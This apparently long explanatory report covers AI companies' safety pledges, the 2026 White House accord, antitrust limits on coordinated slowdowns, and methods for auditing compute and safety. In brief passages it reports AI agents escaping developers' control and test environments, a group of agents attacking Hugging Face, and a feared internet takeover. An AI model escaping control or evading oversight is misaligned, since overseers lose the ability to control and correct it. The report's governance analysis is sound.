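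OpenAI also did not test its newest models after extra training on dangerous material, as its safety framework required. When the company revised the framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out that the new version no longer required these tests. OpenAI had left this out of its own list of changes.

Outsiders can compare two versions of a published policy, but they usually can't check whether a company has kept a promise about resources, even one with an exact number. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported from insiders' accounts that the team had never got near that amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

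The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, has outside experts grade companies on their overall safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

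These grades reflect both what companies do and what the experts think they should do, so a company could keep all its promises and still get a D. They also predate the incidents of 2026. The three leading developers had the three best grades, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that weak developers take the biggest risks. But leading companies can also afford more safety staff.

### Promises that depend on rivals

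In the same revision of April 15, 2025, OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the real-world risk had actually changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would make the adjustment only if it judged that doing so did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

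OpenAI reasoned that a rival's careless release would raise the danger whatever OpenAI did, which would limit how much good its own safeguards could do. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the company, told Fortune that OpenAI was signaling that none of its safety promises were fixed and that competition governed its decisions.

Anthropic's policy had included a similar provision in a footnote since October 2024. On February 24, 2026, the company went much further with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves some of the strictest safeguards to the second list. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay a model only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its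 models, with outside review in some cases, and a published plan for its safety work.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also wrote that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the federal government had made little progress on safety rules.

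Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the greater openness but worried about losing the fixed thresholds. Without a point at which a company must stop, the danger can grow a little with each model and never set off an alarm. He also saw the change as evidence that methods for measuring and reducing the risks were falling behind the models.

The companies' argument follows from the stag hunt described earlier, in which a company loses 3 if it is careful while its rival is careless, but earns 1 if it is careless too. If a company in that position promises to be careful whatever its rivals do, nobody should expect it to keep the promise. It is easier to believe a company that promises to be careful as long as its rivals are. Such a promise may also discourage a rival from cutting corners, because the rival can expect others to follow.

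Tying a company's safeguards to those of its rivals works only if the promise holds in both directions. OpenAI's provision allows it to lower its safeguards when a rival is careless, but does not oblige it to raise them when rivals become more careful. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and may have to do so while that rival's new model is taking its customers. It has promised to announce any adjustment, which at least lets outsiders challenge the decision.

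A single careless company can trigger such a provision, so it protects less as the number of developers grows. If each of ten rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping up comparable safeguards, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one won't. Open-weight models raise that chance, since anyone who downloads one can remove many of its safeguards.

Whether one more careless company adds much danger depends on the kind of danger. If a criminal can already get instructions for a weapon from one model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds fairly little. But models can also escape their developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Each poorly guarded model is a separate source of that danger, so a company can't justify its own carelessness by pointing to a rival's.

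Small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a careless release creates a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, and each of four other companies would add one percentage point by relaxing its own safeguards. Each company might consider its own contribution negligible, but if all four relax their safeguards, the chance rises to 14 percent.

With provisions like these, the companies are honest about their incentives, but they also keep a way out of their pledges that no outsider controls. Anthropic is the more candid of the two in its revision, admitting that it does not expect to follow some of its own recommendations alone. The revision also leaves the public with less protection if nobody else adopts those recommendations.

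### The White House accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies' models broke out of their test environments. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump wants the government to use for AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

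Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
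3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The 2023 commitments didn't provide for anyone to check whether companies kept them. The accord partly fixes this, but its checkers either work for the company or, like the auditor, report to its board. The accord also has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies may advance.

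This is roughly what one would expect from a text that a competitor wrote for its rivals to sign. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea for the accord and circulated the draft before the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was something "the whole industry could come to". Terms that suit every company, including the least cautious, are unlikely to burden any of them much.

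Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although their heads attended the lunch and both companies had signed the commitments of 2023 and 2024. No Chinese developer is among the signatories, though Zhipu had signed in Seoul.

The signatories disagree with some of the government's advisers about what comes next. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord leaves open the possibility of regulation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In 2023, too, the companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

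In October the government formed the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3 it met the six companies, and they agreed on the accord's first deadlines. The table lists these deadlines (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*) and adds what each leaves open.

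| Deadline | What each company agreed to | What the deadline leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How many people it needs and whether it can stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see and when the audit must be finished |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
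| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict they must be and whether they are the same for every company |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | What happens if the meeting is late or finds a breach |

The last item is worded more weakly than the rest. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House wrote that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, so a company could miss that date without breaking its pledge.

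A company can meet every December deadline by hiring people and publishing a plan. The January standards matter more because they will show whether the six companies have agreed on a common minimum or each written its own. In that second case, a company that fears falling behind can choose an easy standard and fully comply with it. A common minimum is possible, since the companies agreed in September to meet regularly to develop standards together. Auditors can find out only as much as their access allows, and the accord leaves that access to be decided later.

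### What a pledge without penalties can do

A pledge can still discourage corner-cutting, because a company that breaks a public promise may lose customers, staff or political goodwill. Exposure works like the fine in the first prisoner's dilemma above. If exposure would lose a company 3 units and is 50 percent likely, the expected loss of 1.5 units is enough to keep the company careful while its rival is careful. But even a certain loss of 3 units would not outweigh the 4 units that the company gains by joining a careless rival. A pledge may therefore help keep careful companies careful, but it is unlikely to make them careful again once one of them has started to race.

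A written promise makes a breach more likely to be exposed because people know what to look for. The parliamentarians who criticized Google could cite a document that Google had signed. The Financial Times could compare OpenAI's tests with the ones OpenAI's framework called for, and a watchdog group did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex. An engineer who objects to a shortened test can cite the company's own policy, which is a stronger argument than a personal opinion. A clear promise also makes it easier for rivals to distinguish a breach from an honest difference of opinion.

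Pledges can also have legal consequences. American companies don't have to promise to test their models in a particular way, but if they tell customers that they do, the claim must be true. The Federal Trade Commission can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. Its chairman also helps lead the new task force, Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations.

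The threat of legal action also gives companies a reason to promise less. A broken promise to test every model for four weeks is much easier to prove than a failure to "aim" at something. A company's lawyers will therefore prefer vague wording, conditions and the right to revise the policy at any time. Frank warnings can also protect a company. According to Basu, Anthropic warns investors in its leaked stock market prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who have read that will find it hard to argue later that the company hid the danger. The warning gives no such protection to the customers and bystanders a catastrophe would harm.

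## May competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

If the companies that signed the White House accord had also agreed with each other to limit how fast they develop AI, they might have broken the law. American antitrust law forbids most agreements between rivals to produce less, and an agreement to improve products more slowly may count as one. Four subscribers to AI services are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) over an alleged agreement of this kind.

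### The call to slow down

By late June 2026, Anthropic had said publicly that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that the company's lawyers might have good reason to advise against doing so. On July 28, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

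Amodei (2026) took up their phrase on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could go wrong. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, not to stop training them.

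Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei called some forms of the second step "legally challenging". He asked the government to mediate the companies' talks or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

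His main rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

The reaction in Washington was less welcoming. Late that night David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call was just another bid for "regulatory capture", or rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give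 such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. On September 15 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

A company can lawfully accept Sacks's dare alone, but it then falls behind its rivals. Accepting it together reduces that disadvantage, but the companies may have to defend their agreement in court. Altman said on September 14 that OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

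### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) explains their theory of harm. Subscribers pay for a company's best models and for continuing improvements, so if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, the same monthly price buys less than it would have under competition. The plaintiffs call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They are asking for three times that amount, which antitrust law allows, and for a court order to end the alleged agreement.

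Even a small loss per subscriber can become a large claim. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and an agreed slowdown makes it worth 10 percent less. Each subscriber then loses $24 a year and can claim three times that, or $72. With 10 million subscribers, the claims total $720 million for each year of the slowdown.

The plaintiffs will find it hard to prove any loss. They concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product, because it dates from September and development takes months. Google's four releases in seven weeks that autumn don't look like a slowdown, although the plaintiffs could reply that Google would otherwise have released more or better models.

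The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

As of October 3, the court had not ruled on the claims or allowed the four to represent other subscribers. The companies' responses were due on October 14 and 15, and a magistrate judge will hold the first case conference on December 23.

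### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

The plaintiffs rely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They treat a few kinds of agreement as automatically illegal, or "illegal per se", and refuse to hear any justification. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output, because the Supreme Court considers them very likely to harm competition.

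Felstead points out that a coordinated pause takes the form of an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court that saw it as an output limit would rule it illegal without considering whether it made anyone safer.

A limit on pace is harder to classify, because the companies could still sell as many subscriptions as they liked. The *Buist* plaintiffs argue that such a limit restricts both output and quality. The companies could answer that courts generally treat a practice as automatically illegal only if they know it well, and that judges have little experience with rivals slowing their research for safety. If the court applies the rule of reason, the plaintiffs will have to show that the agreement harmed competition as a whole, which usually takes years and a lot of expert evidence.

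### When do public statements make an agreement?

Section 1 does not apply to a company that slows down on its own. Companies may also watch and match each other, since courts have long held that similar conduct alone does not prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that judges should dismiss complaints that describe similar conduct but no facts suggesting an agreement. The pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which each company adjusts its speed to its rival's, could therefore be lawful if each company decides for itself.

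Rivals can breach Section 1 through a shared understanding, even without a signed contract, and they can reach that understanding in public. The government can also act against a company that invites a rival to collude before the rival accepts. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. It accused Valassis of using a public call with stock analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war. The FTC brought the case under a different law, which does not require a completed agreement.

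The *Buist* complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports and cites no internal documents. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' posts as acceptance. They also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. The request is weak evidence, because a careful company would also ask about conduct that turns out to be legal.

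The posts are weak evidence of an agreed speed. Musk's three words didn't commit SpaceXAI to anything specific. Altman committed OpenAI only to the first step, observation by evaluators, which does not limit what a company sells. Nobody named a rate, a starting date or a penalty. The private meetings may matter more. The plaintiffs allege that representatives of the companies have met regularly in a working group since July. Comparing test results there would probably carry little legal risk, but discussing release dates would be much harder to defend.

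The legal risk grows as an agreement becomes more effective. Felstead notes that commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties help a pause to hold, but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. In the stag hunt above, a company earns 6 if it and its rival are both careful, and 5 if it cuts corners while its rival is careful. Suppose the companies can trust each other only if they sign an agreement, which exposes each to an expected legal cost of 1.5. Being careful together is then worth only 4.5, so each would do better by cutting corners, even if it fully trusted the other to be careful.

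### Why safety is a weak defense

The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so an industry that thinks it should be an exception has to persuade Congress.

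Even under the rule of reason, courts mainly count benefits to competition. A shared safety test may qualify because it helps customers compare models. A lower risk of catastrophe for people who aren't customers is harder to count as such a benefit, so this externality is of little use to companies defending a slowdown in court, even though it gives the public its best reason to want one.

Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward AI companies than they were toward the engineers, because the dangers of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. An antitrust expert polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that if safety could excuse harm to competition, companies could ask courts to accept many other social goals as excuses too. Even a company that expects to win may avoid cooperating, because it would first have to spend years in court.

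### The position in the European Union

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, where all of them sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit or control "technical development". An agreement to slow AI development fits that description closely.

European law is nevertheless more open to justification, because any kind of agreement can in principle be defended. Rivals may restrict competition if their agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

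The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has both approved and punished agreements that limit what companies develop or sell. In 1999 it approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing and importing the least efficient models, and counted the environmental benefit in the agreement's favor. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

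A rule that no company releases a model until it passes a safety test resembles the washing machine agreement, because it keeps the worst products off the market. A cap on capabilities is closer to the carmakers' agreement because it holds back the best products, although its purpose would be to protect the public. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the conditions, and a mistake can lead to a fine of up to 10 percent of their worldwide annual revenue.

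### From shared reports to an agreed pause

Much safety cooperation doesn't limit anyone's output. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. The table ranks four forms of cooperation by how much each restricts what a company may develop or sell.

| Form of cooperation | Risk under US law | What would raise the risk |
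|---|---|---|
| Sharing data on incidents, such as how a model escaped a test | Low, since each company still decides what to develop and sell | Revealing prices, customers or release plans |
| Joint standards for testing | Fairly low, if each company decides what to do with the results | Designing tests that smaller rivals cannot afford |
| Common conditions for release | High, since each company gives up some freedom to sell | Conditions that go beyond a specific danger |
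| An agreed pause | Highest, since it is an output limit in form | Covering all new models, with no condition for resuming |

Fear of antitrust law may already limit even the legally safer forms of cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models already on the market. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models to avoid regulators' attention. Tests before release are more useful because the developer can still fix the model before customers have it.

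A promise can also move to a lower row of the table as a company carries it out. OpenAI could lawfully keep the first half of its promise, which is to stop competing with a safety-conscious project. The second half is to assist that project, which would presumably have to accept the help, and two rivals would then be agreeing that one of them leaves the race.

The legal risk of a pause also depends on how it is arranged. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others. The others then pause work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and reduced to an agreed level. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to join a pause, and the most if the companies formally agree to pause. In an intermediate version, each company signs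 a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a formal agreement but still risky, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

### Ways to make cooperation lawful

The quickest remedy is guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC, which enforce antitrust law. They had joint guidelines that described "safety zones" for cooperation between competitors, but withdrew them as outdated in December 2024, over the dissent of Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. In 2026 they opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and several submitters asked for protection for AI safety work.

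Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. Most of the experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance or such letters would help. A judge may give a letter some weight, but it doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. The *Buist* plaintiffs could have filed their case even if the companies had obtained a letter.

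Registration under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act also offers some protection against private lawsuits. Courts must judge a joint research venture covered by the act under the rule of reason, and if its members have notified the agencies, they pay only actual damages. In the example above, the companies would owe each subscriber $24 instead of $72. Joint testing and the exchange of research findings could qualify, but the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. These restrictions would have to be public, temporary and open to review.

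Congress could go further and grant a full exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 for a similarly narrow exemption, which would let AI developers share information about threats. That exemption would cover the first row of the table but not the last. AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

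The last remedy is to replace the agreement with a government order. If a law required every developer to stop at a certain level of capability, companies could stop by obeying it, without agreeing with each other. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Companies can lawfully ask for such a law together, because American courts protect joint lobbying even when its aim is to limit competition. In November, Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of development.

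Encouragement from officials does not make an agreement among competitors lawful. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defense that the government had known about and tolerated their scheme to raise prices. The White House accord would therefore offer its signatories little protection if they used their regular meetings to agree on release dates. Its actual terms are less risky because they concern controls and audits.

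### Would an exemption protect the public or the leaders?

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he published his plan and that every part of the plan benefits the company. Karpf thinks Amodei favors only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as a legal duty for rivals to adopt the tests and audits it already uses. Karpf also argues that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model for his evaluators, are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

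A successful safety agreement and a cartel both make their members richer, so you can't tell them apart by profits alone. In the first prisoner's dilemma above, two companies that agree to be careful earn 6 each instead of 3, and a price-fixing deal could have the same payoffs. Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An economist would recognize this as the solution to a coordination problem, but the *Buist* plaintiffs quote it as evidence against him. The two kinds of deal differ in how they affect everyone else, and companies that negotiate in private have little reason to give priority to those effects.

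Supporters of a narrow exemption can answer part of this criticism. Felstead opposes any general release from antitrust law and wants conditions that prevent companies from using safety cooperation to hide ordinary collusion. A law could, for example, allow companies to exchange incident reports but not to discuss prices or release dates. Karpf's charge that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is also only partly fair, since Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company.

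Whether a slowdown protects the leading developers depends partly on whom it binds. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind, so a three-month pause that bound only the leaders could erase their advantage. A pause that bound every developer would preserve it, and the leaders could keep selling the best models without having to improve them. Critics of an antitrust exemption therefore have most reason to fear one broad enough to allow a pause by every developer. If the government ordered the pause instead, the leaders would keep the same advantage, but they would not decide how long the pause lasted or what ended it.

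## What would have to be monitored, and who could see it?

Whether companies agree on a limit or a government imposes one, someone has to check that each company keeps to it. How hard that is depends on what the rule limits. Checking whether a safety test was thorough, for example, is harder than checking whether a data center is running at full capacity, which an electricity meter can show. The table lists six things a commitment might cover.

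| What the rule limits | Evidence | Who holds it | How soon it appears | How to comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for a training run | Chip counts, running times, electricity use, training logs | The developer, its cloud provider, chip sellers, the power company | Days (logs) to a month or more (bills) | Divide one run into several |
| Share of computing power spent on capability research | Records of what each computing job was for | The developer | Weeks, if it records every job | Label capability experiments as safety research |
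| Internal deployment | Records of who uses which model, and for what | The developer | At once for staff, often months later for outsiders | Call the model an experiment |
| Safeguards at release | Test results and the model itself | The developer, then anyone who uses the model | On the day of release | Run tests that are too short or too familiar to find faults |
| Security | Access records, results of staged break-ins | The developer and its security contractors | Sometimes only after a theft | Narrow the standard so that it leaves out the hardest threats |
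| Safety effort | Budgets, staff lists, testing schedules | The developer and its employees | Each quarter for spending, perhaps years for results | Move people to a safety team without changing their work |

In most rows, the developer holds the best evidence. Computing power is the main exception, because other companies supply the chips, the electricity and often the data center.

### Why care is harder to check than computing power

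Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, base their proposed treaty between the United States, China and other countries on computing power. The same reasoning applies to companies. If a developer understated the size of a training run, a monitor could check its figure against the records of its suppliers, who have no part in its plans.

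Safety work has no standard unit of measurement. Two teams can each record four weeks of testing on a model, even if one searches for new dangers and the other repeats familiar tests. Good test results are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a model does no harm in 300 test tasks, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that it does harm in fewer than about 1 percent of such tasks. A model that carries out a million tasks a day could still do harm thousands of times a day.

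*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore argues that outside investigators should focus on producing evidence, as scientists do, instead of checking a company's claims against a list.

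But computing power is only a stand-in for danger. Scher and colleagues point out that training methods keep improving, so a fixed cap on computing power allows more capable models every year. A rule could limit the growth of capabilities directly, but that growth is hard to measure, even from inside a company. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 and estimated that the company's models' scores on a combined index of tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). If a rule had forbidden Anthropic to go more than twice as fast as before, this estimate could not have settled whether the company had complied.

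Speed is easier to check when a rule defines it in calendar time, for instance as a minimum wait between finishing a model and using it to build the next one. An inspector then needs only two dates, though the company may be the only one that knows them.

### Counting computing power

The size of a training run is the number of calculations, or operations, it takes. An inspector can estimate this number in two ways. The first starts from the hardware. If 50,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and work at 40 percent of capacity for 58 days, together they perform about 10²⁶ operations.

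The second estimate is based on the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore also needs about 10²⁶ operations. If the hardware estimate is twice the model estimate, the company has to explain how it used the remaining computation, which may have gone into failed experiments or a second model.

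Cloud providers could supply the hardware figure because they bill by the number of chips and hours used, but they usually don't know what a customer's chips are computing. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers report foreign customers who train powerful models. The proposal would not have covered American developers. Providers are also not always neutral, since Google trains its models in its own data centers, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in developers that rent theirs.

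Chips can also provide evidence through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Anyone who has the manufacturer's certificates can check the signature remotely. Nvidia's data-center chips have had this ability since the H100, which went on sale in 2022. Their attestations can show that the chips are genuine and run approved low-level software, but not how many operations they have performed or whether they were training a model.

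The more useful kind of attestation is still a proposal. Scher and colleagues want monitors to establish first whether chips are training new models or running existing ones (inference). Their treaty would have its members develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to check this. Until those exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Congress is considering a simpler measure, the Chip Security bill, which is one of three bills that Amodei supports, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The bill would require exported chips to verify their location, which helps find smuggled chips but doesn't show what the chips are doing.

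How much inspectors would have to monitor depends on the cap on training runs. Scher and colleagues would forbid runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². They would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. At 40 percent of capacity, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²². Someone could therefore still secretly carry out a run large enough to require approval.

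These limits are meant to halt progress. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is over the limit. A rule meant only to slow the leading companies could set a far higher cap, and inspectors could then monitor only the largest data centers.

### Audits and assurance levels

An outside audit can check promises that can't be verified from a developer's electricity use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such an audit as one in which a third party, with deep and secure access to private information, rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and compares its systems and practices with relevant standards. Miles Brundage, who with Askell and Hadfield wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation, published the proposal with more than 30 other experts when he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

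The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far an audit can be relied on. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a system. According to The Decoder, this roughly matches current practice, in which outsiders run a few tests with restricted access. At level 4, verification is continuous and should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI calls this level "treaty-grade" because countries that distrust each other would need it.

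METR's review of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 shows what auditors can do with limited access. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, filled in a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. A review like this can catch something a developer has overlooked, but it would probably not reveal that a developer had left out its worst results on purpose.

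Even honest tests may not settle whether a model is below a danger threshold. In June, METR (2026) tested an earlier model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities because the tasks were not hard enough. A developer could therefore dispute for months whether its model has reached the capability level above which a rule applies.

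Audits also happen at intervals. If an auditor comes once a year and a breach is equally likely on any day, the next visit is on average six months after the breach. In the quarterly example above, six months is the longest lag at which the threat of retaliation still deters a company with a δ of 0.5.

More frequent audits would need more auditors, and Fortune (2026) lists finding enough qualified people as one obstacle. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says that evaluators test models in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's parameters. Testing only the model can also miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

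### What Anthropic's evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators can check on a company between audits. Amodei wants them to check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

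EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR may publish its findings without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain kinds of sensitive information and decides what information qualifies.

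Under the earlier terms, METR depended more on Anthropic's goodwill. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. Anthropic removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions, but if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers could not have known about it.

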